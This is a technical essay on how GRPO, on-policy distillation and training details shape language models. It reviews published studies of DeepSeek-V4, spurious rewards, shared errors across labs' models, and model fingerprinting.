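DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, in two sizes, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters (Hugging Face, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two stages of training after pretraining.

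In the first stage, DeepSeek trains separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding. Each goes through fine-tuning and then GRPO with rewards for its own field. The report does not give the objective for this stage, but describes the settings as "closely aligned" with DeepSeek's earlier work, which contains more than one formula. Elsewhere, the report mentions reference models in passing, which suggests that DeepSeek kept a KL term.

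DeepSeek-V3.2 also began with specialists, but used them to write training data for the final model, which then went through thousands of steps of GRPO on mixed tasks. V4 replaces that last run with on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those that a specialist, called the teacher, gives at the same positions. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, and the loss is

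$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i})$$

where π_θ is the student, π_{E_i} is the i-th specialist and w_i is its weight. This loss has no rewards, groups or advantages, so the second stage cannot add new artifacts of GRPO. It can only pass on those that the specialists already have.

On-policy distillation is well suited to passing on a teacher's artifacts because, with one teacher, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. An exact match would copy the teacher's confidence in each token, its preference for one method of solution over another, and its probability of ending the answer at each point. DeepSeek compares the full vocabulary at every position, so the student learns about unlikely tokens as well. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes software that saves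 memory by comparing only the teacher's most likely tokens, which would lose information about the unlikely ones.

The direction of the divergence may make narrow habits easier to pass from teacher to student than variety. If the teacher splits evenly between two methods and the student uses only the first, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the teacher uses the first method 99 percent of the time and the student splits evenly, the loss is 1.61. The loss therefore penalizes the student more for being broader than a narrow teacher than for being narrower than a broad one.

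Having several teachers could dilute their habits. If more than one applies to the same text, and the weights add up to 1, the best student distribution is proportional to

$$\pi_{E_1}^{w_1}\,\pi_{E_2}^{w_2}\cdots\pi_{E_N}^{w_N}$$

Suppose one of two equally weighted teachers gives two tokens probabilities of 99 and 1 percent, and the other gives each 50 percent. The student ends up at 91 and 9 percent, much closer to the confident teacher. Averaging would therefore weaken a quirk of one specialist but preserve a quirk that all the specialists share. If DeepSeek used the same formula for every specialist, they probably share the artifacts of GRPO.

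In practice there may be little averaging, because DeepSeek intends the student to follow whichever specialist suits the task. Length is a special case because the student has to learn several lengths, which DeepSeek set deliberately by training specialists with different length penalties for V4's three levels of reasoning effort.

All of this follows from the loss, not from an experiment. To test it, a laboratory could train two sets of specialists that differ in one GRPO term, distill each set into a separate copy of the same student, and measure how much of the difference remains.

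GLM-5 also ends with on-policy distillation, to recover skills that later stages had eroded, but it compares the teacher and student only on the token the student sampled. The advantage of that token is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, and the rest of the GRPO objective stays in place, including the factor 1/|o_i|. Each token in a long answer is therefore pulled less strongly towards the teacher than a token in a short answer, so the student may copy its teachers less faithfully in long answers. Under GRPO the factor favors long wrong answers, but it does not do so here because this stage does not grade answers as right or wrong.

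Cursor uses a local form of the same idea to train Composer 2.5, which, like its predecessor, starts from Kimi K2.5. The trainers find a turn where the model made a mistake and insert a hint. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model with the hint then acts as the teacher for the model without it, at that turn only. The announcement does not mention the averaging rule or the other GRPO terms.

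### The same recipe in different software

A published recipe that specifies only "GRPO", a learning rate and a group size can give different results in TRL, verl and Open-R1, even when it is copied exactly. These three open-source training code bases have not all averaged the loss in the same way.

For example, a batch might contain two groups, one with 2,500 tokens in total and one with 25,000. If the software averages within each answer or within each group, the two groups have equal weight before it applies the advantages. If it averages over all the tokens in the batch, the second group gets 91 percent of the weight. The number of processors can also change the weights, even with the same settings. If each group is on its own processor and the software averages there first, the two groups have equal weight again.

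Libraries also differ in how they calculate the standard deviation and the gradient of the KL term. GRPO is therefore best understood as a family of methods, and two laboratories that report using it may share little beyond comparing each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

Some effects on the finished model come from code unrelated to the objective. GLM-5 reads long texts by selecting the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for each token. When Zhipu used fast selection routines that could give slightly different results on each run, performance collapsed within a few steps and entropy dropped sharply. A slower routine that always gave the same result solved the problem. Rounding caused a similar problem at Cursor, where a fast approximate division in low-precision arithmetic made training diverge after roughly a hundred steps.

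DeepSeek's researchers warn that interruptions during training can teach a model to write shorter answers. In a large cluster, hardware failures and urgent jobs stop some answers halfway. If the system restarts these from scratch, short answers are more likely to finish before the next interruption, so the training data contains too many of them. With an interruption every 10,000 tokens on average, an answer of 1,000 tokens would finish 90 percent of the time and one of 10,000 tokens only 37 percent. The researchers avoid this bias by saving every token as the model generates it and resuming from where it stopped.

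## Separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the starting model

Laboratories use different starting models, training data and rewards as well as different formulas, so a difference between two released models could come from any of these. Researchers can narrow down the cause by keeping some of them fixed and varying the rest.

### Eighteen training runs on two starting models

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, asked whether training runs by different groups improve a model on the same problems. Eight of the 18 runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model specialized for mathematics. Sixteen of the resulting models are public, including one that Liu and colleagues released with their work on Dr. GRPO. Duan trained the other two by on-policy distillation from one of the public models.

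The test problems came mostly from mathematics competitions, and Duan removed any that appeared in several known training sets. Each starting model attempted most problems 256 times, and each trained model 64 times. The main analysis covers problems that the starting model solved at least once but in fewer than a tenth of its attempts. There were 156 of these for the distilled model and 249 for Qwen2.5-Math. The gain on a problem is the trained model's success rate minus the starting model's.

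Some runs are closely related, such as the two distilled ones and their teacher, and would agree for that reason alone. Duan's main comparison therefore uses five unrelated runs on the distilled model and eight on Qwen2.5-Math.

To measure agreement, Duan splits the runs on one starting model into two halves, averages the gains on each problem within each half, and correlates the two sets of averages. Call the average correlation over all such splits r. An average over all the runs is steadier than an average over half of them, and a standard formula estimates its reliability R:

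$$R=\frac{2r}{1+r},\qquad \text{noise ceiling}=\sqrt{R}$$

The noise ceiling is the highest correlation with the average gains that any prediction made before training should reach. It would be 1 if every run improved the same problems by the same amounts, and about 0 if the runs had nothing in common. Duan found a ceiling of 0.89 for the distilled model and 0.90 for Qwen2.5-Math. A ceiling of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between the halves.

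Single runs agree much less than these figures suggest:

| Share of the variance in one run's gains | Distilled model | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Common to the runs | 28% | 36% |
| Sampling noise | 5% | 7% |
| Specific to the run | 67% | 57% |

The difference comes from averaging. Averaging the eight runs on Qwen2.5-Math leaves the common 36 parts of the variance unchanged and reduces the other 64 to an eighth, or 8. The common part is then 36/44 of the variance, or 82 percent, and the square root of 0.82 is about 0.90. For the five runs on the distilled model, the same arithmetic gives 0.81 instead of the reported 0.89, possibly because it assumes that all runs vary equally.

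Some of the agreement could also come from measurement error, because every gain is calculated by subtracting the same estimate of the starting model's success rate. If that estimate is too low on some problem, every run seems to have improved on that problem. When Duan used separate estimates for the two halves, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84, so most of the agreement is real. The agreement also held on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions, where both ceilings were 0.89.

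The gains were much less similar between starting models than between runs on the same model. On 152 problems that both starting models solved at least once but no more than half the time, gains were still highly consistent across runs on each model, with ceilings of 0.90 and 0.91. But the average gains on one model correlated with those on the other at only 0.25 (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.42), or about 0.31 after dividing by the two ceilings to allow for noise.

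The low correlation is surprising because the two starting models are related: DeepSeek made the distilled one by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on text from DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on another model's text may therefore be enough to change most of what later reinforcement learning improves. However, Duan let the distilled model and its descendants write up to 31,744 tokens per answer and the Qwen2.5-Math models only 3,072, so the token limits could explain part of the difference.

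Labels for topic, type of answer, number of steps and similar visible features of the problems captured only 2 percent of the predictable variance in gains on the distilled model. The gains of another model trained from the same start predicted those of a new run better than a combination of all the signals available before training. The correlations were 0.52 versus 0.33 on the distilled model and 0.34 versus 0.17 on Qwen2.5-Math.

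Duan's two distillation runs are also relevant to how DeepSeek-V4's specialists pass on their habits. The runs' average gains had a correlation of 0.82 with their teacher's, compared with a median of 0.50 for pairs of unrelated runs on the same starting model. A student trained this way seems to acquire much of its teacher's pattern of gains, at least when both come from the same starting model.

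Some of what runs have in common is a correction of formatting rather than a change in reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math often fails to end with a final answer in the required format, and reinforcement learning corrects this. Duan excluded the problems where this failure was frequent. Including them raises the share of a single run's variance that is common across runs from 36 to 87 percent. An outsider who compared these models might attribute their similarity to the optimizer, when training had mostly corrected the same defect in their starting model.

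The study covers only mathematics, two 1.5-billion-parameter models and closely related algorithms. The public runs also differ in data, algorithm and random seed at once, so nobody can tell how much of the run-specific 67 or 57 percent comes from the algorithm. Duan measured success on problems, not length, confidence or style, so these figures would not reveal an artifact such as longer wrong answers even if every run shared it.

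### Training changes many of the same weights

Runs from the same starting model also resemble each other internally. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of released models before and after reinforcement learning. Across ten models and seven algorithms, training changed only about 5 to 30 percent of the weights. It changed 14 percent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94 percent.

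The researchers conjecture that so few weights change because the model learns from text close to what it already writes. The KL term and gradient clipping had little effect on how many weights changed. Gradient clipping limits the total size of an update and is separate from GRPO's clipping of probability ratios.

Mukherjee and colleagues then trained the same starting model twice with different random seeds. Each run changed 36.7 percent of the weights, and the two sets of changed weights overlapped by about 60.5 percent, compared with the 36.7 percent expected by chance. They report that overlap also stayed well above chance when they changed the training data or the algorithm. The starting model therefore seems to help determine which weights training changes, regardless of the algorithm.

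Rounding may account for part of this. The models store weights in bfloat16, a compact number format with larger steps between larger numbers. The steps are about 0.0005 near 0.1 and about 0.000008 near 0.001, so a change of 0.0001 would be rounded away in a weight of 0.1 but not in one of 0.001. All runs from one starting model begin with the same small weights, so the sets of weights that change could overlap for this reason even if the runs had learned different things.

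Overlap also doesn't measure direction, since two runs can change the same weight in opposite ways. To find an effect of the algorithm, researchers would have to compare the overlap between runs with different algorithms to the overlap between runs that differ only in seed, because a new seed alone leaves about 40 percent of the changed weights unmatched.

### The same random rewards help one model and harm another

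The same algorithm and reward can produce opposite results with different starting models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several different rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 percentage points with rewards for correct answers, 24.1 points with rewards for wrong answers, and 21.4 points with random rewards.

Chen and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that several other model families did not show similarly large gains and that base Llama models reliably got worse. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so any real improvement must come from something the model could already do.

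*Spurious Rewards* proposes that GRPO's clipping can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the reward is meaningless, because the upper clipping limit favors tokens that are already likely, as the theory of clipping predicts. Whether this helps depends on which habits the training strengthens.

Two hypothetical models each use one method on 70 percent of problems and an alternative on the rest. In the first model, the usual method succeeds 60 percent of the time and the alternative 30 percent. In the second, these success rates are reversed. If training makes both models use their usual method 90 percent of the time, accuracy rises from 51 to 57 percent in the first and falls from 39 to 33 percent in the second. The same artifact of the formula would then look like better reasoning in one laboratory's model and worse reasoning in another's.

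Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times, with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it, which is good evidence that clipping is not the main cause of the gains.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. They calculate that, for one answer, clipping contributes at most about a seventeenth as much to the training objective as the unclipped part does. But with random rewards the unclipped part is mostly noise, which partly cancels and so grows only with √n over n answers, while a bias from clipping grows with n. A bias at that upper limit would equal the noise after about 300 answers, and each of their batches had 2,048.

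Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math saw the MATH-500 problems during pretraining, and that further training only makes it recall the answers more reliably. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested GRPO with random rewards, inverted rewards, and rewards for matching a popular wrong answer. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, it found substantial contamination of Qwen-Math on this benchmark and suggested that random rewards mostly reinforce memorized answers.

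*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to locate the layers where training switches a model from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly after. A question the model had learned to solve rather than recall would also fit this definition, so the definition assumes part of what the paper is meant to show.

Chen and colleagues dispute the contamination theory, reporting that a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model also gained from random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent in an unclipped run before the run became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not gain as much. Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain the improvements and that stronger models benefit more. But they also say that the distilled Llama's base model and teacher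 both show contamination on MATH-500. Contamination could therefore be necessary for the gains but not sufficient.

The theory they offer instead does not explain why any model improves. For a group of G answers with c correct, they calculate how much of the push towards correct answers is lost, on average, when the rewards are random:

$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

This loss equals the entire push that correct rewards would have given, so the average push is zero. The loss is also the same whether 2 or 14 of 16 answers are correct. The formula may help explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise.

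Some of the gains may come from how researchers measured the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared accuracy figures from several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results, starting with *Spurious Rewards*. If a poor prompt or a strict answer format makes the starting score too low, training can raise the score by teaching the model how to present its answers. Duan's results for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, which often failed to give a final answer, make this plausible. Chen and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes hurt.

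The cause of the gains is still unsettled. But whether training strengthens habits, memories or formatting, it acts on something already in the starting model, so a laboratory with a different starting model should not expect the same change.

### Different algorithms on one starting model

The most direct way to test for an effect of the optimizer is to change only the algorithm and keep the starting model, data and reward fixed. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen3-4B on four tasks: solving grade-school mathematics problems with a code tool (GSM8K), searching for facts to answer questions (HotpotQA), carrying out household tasks in a simulation (ALFWorld), and buying products in a simulated online shop (WebShop). The table gives the success rates as percentages, with ALFWorld tested in unfamiliar settings.

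| Training | GSM8K | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 25.8 | 3.0 | 23.8 |
| GRPO | 83.3 | 59.4 | 74.6 | 44.2 |
| PPO | 78.1 | 56.7 | 72.4 | 46.0 |
| RLOO | 81.6 | 55.2 | 73.5 | 45.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 78.9 | 52.8 | 69.6 | 41.8 |

All four algorithms improved the model by at least 18 points on every task, while the best and worst were never more than 7 points apart. GRPO came first on three tasks and PPO on the shopping task, so the ranking depended on the task.

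The models differed more clearly in behavior than in accuracy. On GSM8K, the model trained with REINFORCE++ gave much shorter responses late in training than the others. Its accuracy stayed fairly high, but its reward was substantially lower. The reward depended on both correct answers and correct format, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a cautious strategy that found answers without earning the full reward.

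A user could notice a difference in length like this, so the experiment suggests that the choice of algorithm can visibly change an otherwise identical model's responses. But because it compares whole algorithms, it cannot show which term shortened the responses. The paper also reports no repeated runs, so the difference could be due to chance, as it could in the Countdown comparison of PPO and GRPO.

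In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on tasks that require up to six dependent tool calls, such as finding the user's location, then nearby restaurants, then the ones that are open. They compared standard GRPO, a batch-normalized version that averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, and DAPO. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | All tasks | Three calls | Four calls | Six calls |
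|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 97.2 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 95.3 |
| Batch-normalized GRPO | 98.6 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| DAPO | 93.2 | 76.0 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

The overall scores are close, but DAPO did much worse on tasks with three calls. Its low score on tasks with six calls is weaker evidence. The published percentages fit a test with 75 three-call tasks but only ten six-call tasks, so the gap between 90 and 70 percent is two tasks. GRPO's 95.3 percent cannot come from a single pass over ten tasks, so its results may come from a different evaluation.

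DAPO's higher clipping limit is unlikely to explain its weakness, because the researchers made only one update per batch. DAPO's other changes, or chance, are more likely explanations.

Changing the reward mattered far more than changing the algorithm. A model trained with the batch-normalized version of GRPO and rewarded only for correct format and a correct final answer reached 66.2 percent overall accuracy and solved none of the tasks with four or more tool calls. Adding rewards for valid tool calls and successful execution raised accuracy to 98.6 percent. Kulkarni and colleagues designed the richer reward, but a 32-point difference is hard to attribute to chance or favorable tuning.

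*TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any difference in accuracy between GRPO, DAPO and OPO when training Qwen3-4B. The TTVS method trains a model on unlabeled test questions and rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer. OPO uses an average weighted by answer length as its baseline.

| Training | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 10.0 | 26.5 |
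| GRPO | 90.3 | 36.7 | 71.1 |
| DAPO | 88.8 | 36.7 | 71.6 |
| OPO | 89.6 | 33.3 | 69.8 |

On AIME, which has 30 problems, the gap between OPO and the others is one problem. The starting model has an unusually large influence here because its majority answers also serve as the reward.

Bai and colleagues compared only accuracy across the algorithms, so these three models could still differ in the length, variety or confidence of their answers. In the calibration experiment on forecasts, models with nearly the same accuracy differed greatly in overconfidence.

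### Faster learning and a higher ceiling

The learning curves in *TIER* show that a comparison of algorithms can also depend on the training step at which it is made. DAPO reached about 90 percent of the maximum reward by step 100, while GRPO stayed at 72 to 75 percent until about step 350 and approached 90 percent only after step 400. A comparison of reward at step 200 would have made DAPO look far better than GRPO, yet DAPO had the lowest test accuracy at the end.

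*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) separates how fast a method learns from how far it can go. It fits a curve to the reward as a function of computing power C:

$$r(C)=r_0+\frac{A-r_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here r₀ is the starting reward, A is the ceiling it approaches during training, and B sets how steeply it climbs. C_mid is the point at which the reward has risen halfway from r₀ to A.

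Suppose two recipes both start at 0.2 with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.6 and reaches the halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.7 but needs 4,000. After 1,000 hours the first recipe leads 0.40 to 0.30. After 16,000 hours the second leads 0.60 to 0.58. A laboratory that chose its recipe from short runs would pick the one with the lower ceiling.

Fitting the whole curve can avoid this mistake. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and, based on the results, combined existing methods into a recipe called ScaleRL. The curve they fitted to the early part of one run closely matched that run's performance after 100,000 GPU-hours.

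*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, says ScaleRL builds on GRPO but uses the CISPO loss. According to the survey's summary, allowing longer answers or using larger batches raised the performance ceiling but slowed early progress. The size of the starting model mattered most. A large mixture-of-experts model needed a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning to overtake an 8-billion-parameter model.

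This suggests that how well training works depends heavily on the starting model, and Duan's results suggest the same about which problems training improves. But the curve measures only reward, so two recipes with the same ceiling could still produce models that differ in the length of their wrong answers or in how confident they sound.

### A design that could identify the optimizer's share

To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the starting model, researchers would need to vary both in the same experiment. For example, they could train three starting models with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using the same data and reward and three random seeds for each combination. That would take 18 runs, as many as Duan compared. Adding two versions of GRPO, one without length normalization and one without division by the standard deviation, would show which of these terms was responsible for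 any difference.

The researchers would then measure behavior such as the length of wrong answers, the variety of solutions and the calibration of stated probabilities. A signature should shift the behavior in the same direction on all three starting models, and by more than changing the random seed does. If the direction depended on the starting model, the formula would still have an effect, but nobody could recognize it without knowing which model that was.

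The experiments on length and calibration each meet part of this standard. Liu and colleagues, who studied length, used two starting models but removed two terms at once. Bereket and Leskovec, who studied calibration, removed a single term but trained only one language model.

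## Whether models from different laboratories share the same traces

Two models can have the same type of quirk, such as long wrong answers, little variety or overconfidence. They can also give the same wrong answer to the same question. A training formula that many laboratories use could easily spread a type of quirk without making models give the same wrong answers, because it acts on the habits each starting model has.

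### One formula, different mistakes

Suppose laboratories A and B train different starting models with the same version of GRPO. Neither laboratory trains on a certain question, which both models always get wrong by answering either 12 or 18. Before training, A's model answers 12 in 60 percent of attempts, and B's model does so in 40 percent. Training makes both models' answers less varied in general, so that A's model now answers 12 in 95 percent of attempts, and B's model answers 18 in 95 percent.

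| Chance that two answers match | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both from A's model | 52% | 90.5% |
| Both from B's model | 52% | 90.5% |
| One from each model | 48% | 9.5% |

The two models now share a quirk, since both repeat themselves, but they make the same mistake far less often than before. If A's model answers 12 with probability ½ + a and B's with probability ½ + b, the chance that their answers match is

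$$\tfrac12+2ab$$

Losing variety increases the magnitudes of a and b without changing their signs. If both starting models had favored 12, the chance of a match would have risen from 52 to 90.5 percent. The same formula can therefore make two laboratories' errors more or less alike, depending on whether their starting models favor the same answer.

Similarly, dividing by response length might make both models' wrong answers long, but the models may get different questions wrong.

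The example assumes that training strengthens existing preferences, which it often does, but not always. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) studies RLVR in a simplified setting and concludes that its success depends on whether the starting model already gives the desired behavior enough probability. Training could therefore also correct different mistakes at different laboratories.

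### The case for a common stamp, and the case against

The best reason to expect models from different laboratories to share quirks is that a training formula pushes models in the same direction wherever its conditions hold. For example, when rewards were random, GRPO's usual clipping lowered entropy in models from three developers.

Shared software and advice also spread the same settings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends starting with plain GRPO. A team that follows this advice and sees no problem will keep all of GRPO's original terms.

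But the guide also recommends replacing terms when problems appear. It suggests Dr. GRPO's changes if answers keep getting longer or easy prompts dominate, DAPO's dynamic sampling if too many groups give no gradient, and a higher upper clipping limit if entropy falls early. Teams that watch for these symptoms will tend to remove the artifacts that cause them. The guide doesn't list overconfidence, which accuracy scores don't measure, so it may be more likely to persist than excessive length.

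Laboratories use different training recipes and rewards, and some rewards, such as Cursor's penalty on effort, could mask a small effect of the GRPO formula. Later fine-tuning or distillation can change the model further. Two laboratories' models can still share a quirk after all these steps, but the fact that both laboratories call their method "GRPO" is a weak reason to expect it.

### A reasoning style that two laboratories share

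Reasoning models from different laboratories share some habits. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. They gave all the models 8,262 problems and had another language model label conversational behavior in the reasoning, such as asking a question and then answering it. The table shows how much more often each behavior appeared in the reasoning models, in percentage points, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the text.

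| Behavior | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering questions | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The two laboratories' released models clearly share this kind of conversational behavior, but GRPO's formula is probably not the cause. The behavior also increased when Kim, Lai and colleagues trained small models with PPO, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. In a distilled version of R1, strengthening an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation improved accuracy. If the behavior helps a model reach correct answers, any algorithm that rewards correctness could reinforce it, so it does not count as an artifact of GRPO.

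### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

The best-known evidence that different laboratories' models are alike comes from prompts with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such prompts, including requests for mottos and metaphors, to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical answers.

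Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some answers shared wording. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

These similarities are less striking next to a suitable baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed answers from 43 of the models. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, and compared with that, almost any two answers to the same prompt look alike. They therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they separated the ideas, which is about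 the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models. The two analyses cover somewhat different models and prompts, but evidently two models' answers can have a similarity of 0.75 without expressing the same idea.

Some excess similarity remains. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61 percent in one of the original experiments, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety. But that experiment compared answers from the same model, so the gap is mainly evidence that models repeat themselves.

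Jiang and colleagues also measured likeness between models more directly. They pooled 1,250 answers to one prompt from 25 models, picked the 50 most similar, and found that about eight models had written them. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be one if the models' answers never overlapped, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. So the models' answers overlap but still differ somewhat from model to model.

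When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river. The models could have learned that preference from human writing, because people have likened time to a river since antiquity. Neither analysis includes human answers for comparison.

These results provide little evidence about GRPO. Jiang and colleagues call the causes unclear and suggest that laboratories may share data or train on text generated by other models. The version of GPT-4o in their comparison dates from November 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 made GRPO popular. Open-ended prompts are also poorly suited to detecting the effects of RLVR, which trains mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

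### The same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests measure shared errors more directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used recorded answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
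| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random choice | 12.7% | 33.3% |

Comparing the models with a random baseline probably exaggerates how much they have in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose three wrong options attract 70, 20 and 10 percent of mistakes. Two models that choose independently with these probabilities will agree 54 percent of the time when both are wrong, which is close to the 60 percent on HELM. A test that people had also taken would show how much of the agreement comes from the questions.

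Kim, Garg and colleagues then looked for what predicts agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. By their regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average should agree 13.5 points more often than two of average accuracy.

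Their main regression has no variable for the optimizer. Two models from one company are likely to share data and software as well as a training algorithm, so the company effect cannot separate the influence of each. The link with accuracy is also a problem because if GRPO makes models more accurate, that alone might make their remaining errors more alike, as could any other successful method.

Hidden relationships between models can also inflate agreement. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, but independent training is very unlikely to produce such a close match.

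Models often shared errors before GRPO was common. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen randomly among the nine wrong options for each question, about 23 percent would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100 percent. Most of the causes of shared errors were therefore probably in place before laboratories adopted GRPO, though GRPO could have strengthened them since.

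### Habits that travel through text

Laboratories often train their models on text from other laboratories' models, and the effects can outlast later reinforcement learning. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, which identifies a model's teacher from the model's answers. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five tags, so it captures sentence structure and ignores most of the content. It then looks for a candidate teacher whose patterns are unusually close to the model's.

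The researchers tested SCOUT on 12 public models descended from two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Ten of the 12 had gone through further training with rewards or self-play, without any new text from R1. SCOUT chose R1 for all 12 on each of four sets of prompts, two mathematical and two conversational. It never chose R1 for the two Qwen models that DeepSeek had used as the starting point for distillation.

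Two laboratories that fine-tune on R1's answers before running GRPO could therefore end up with similar models because they had the same teacher. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, so R1's answers might also carry some of the algorithm's artifacts. By fine-tuning on those answers, a laboratory could pick up an artifact of GRPO, such as a tendency to write long wrong answers, without running GRPO. SCOUT would correctly identify R1 as the source but could not determine which of R1's habits came from GRPO.

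Shared reasoning can spread specific errors too. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took one model's reasoning about a medical calculation, removed any stated answer, and had other models use the remaining reasoning to answer. This raised agreement between models from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent, and some of the added agreement was on wrong answers.

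They also trained two small models on this task with GRPO and passed their reasoning, before and after training, to five other models.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Readers' agreement, before and after | Readers' accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% → 39% | 30% → 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25% → 46% | 25% → 44% |

The readers agreed more for both models, but they were more accurate only for the Llama model. For the distilled model, two readers can both be right at most 29 percent of the time on average, so at least 10 of the 39 points must be agreement on wrong answers. GRPO seems to have made the distilled model's reasoning lead readers to a more definite conclusion without making it more reliable.

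The effect went in the same direction for both starting models, as expected of a shared trace. But Pal and colleagues did not train the models with any other optimizer, so learning the task by another method might have had the same effect. Their results also concern models that read the same reasoning, and two GRPO-trained models that work separately might agree much less.

### What fingerprints recover

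Researchers have developed several ways to identify where a model came from, which they call fingerprints. Most recover the starting model. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, subtract a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones at each layer. They average these differences over the middle layers to get a single direction, which they call the refusal vector.

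Fine-tuning usually changes this direction only moderately, while independently trained models have almost unrelated directions. The method matched all 76 derived models tested to the correct base family out of six. These included compressed, fine-tuned and merged models, but none trained with reinforcement learning. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models by their most likely next tokens. The researchers give each model 250 fixed prompts and list its top 20 tokens for each. They calculate two models' similarity by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either list, then averaging over the prompts. From this they subtract the overlap they find when they pair lists from different prompts.

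| Relationship between the models | Similarity after subtraction |
|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.33 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.17 |

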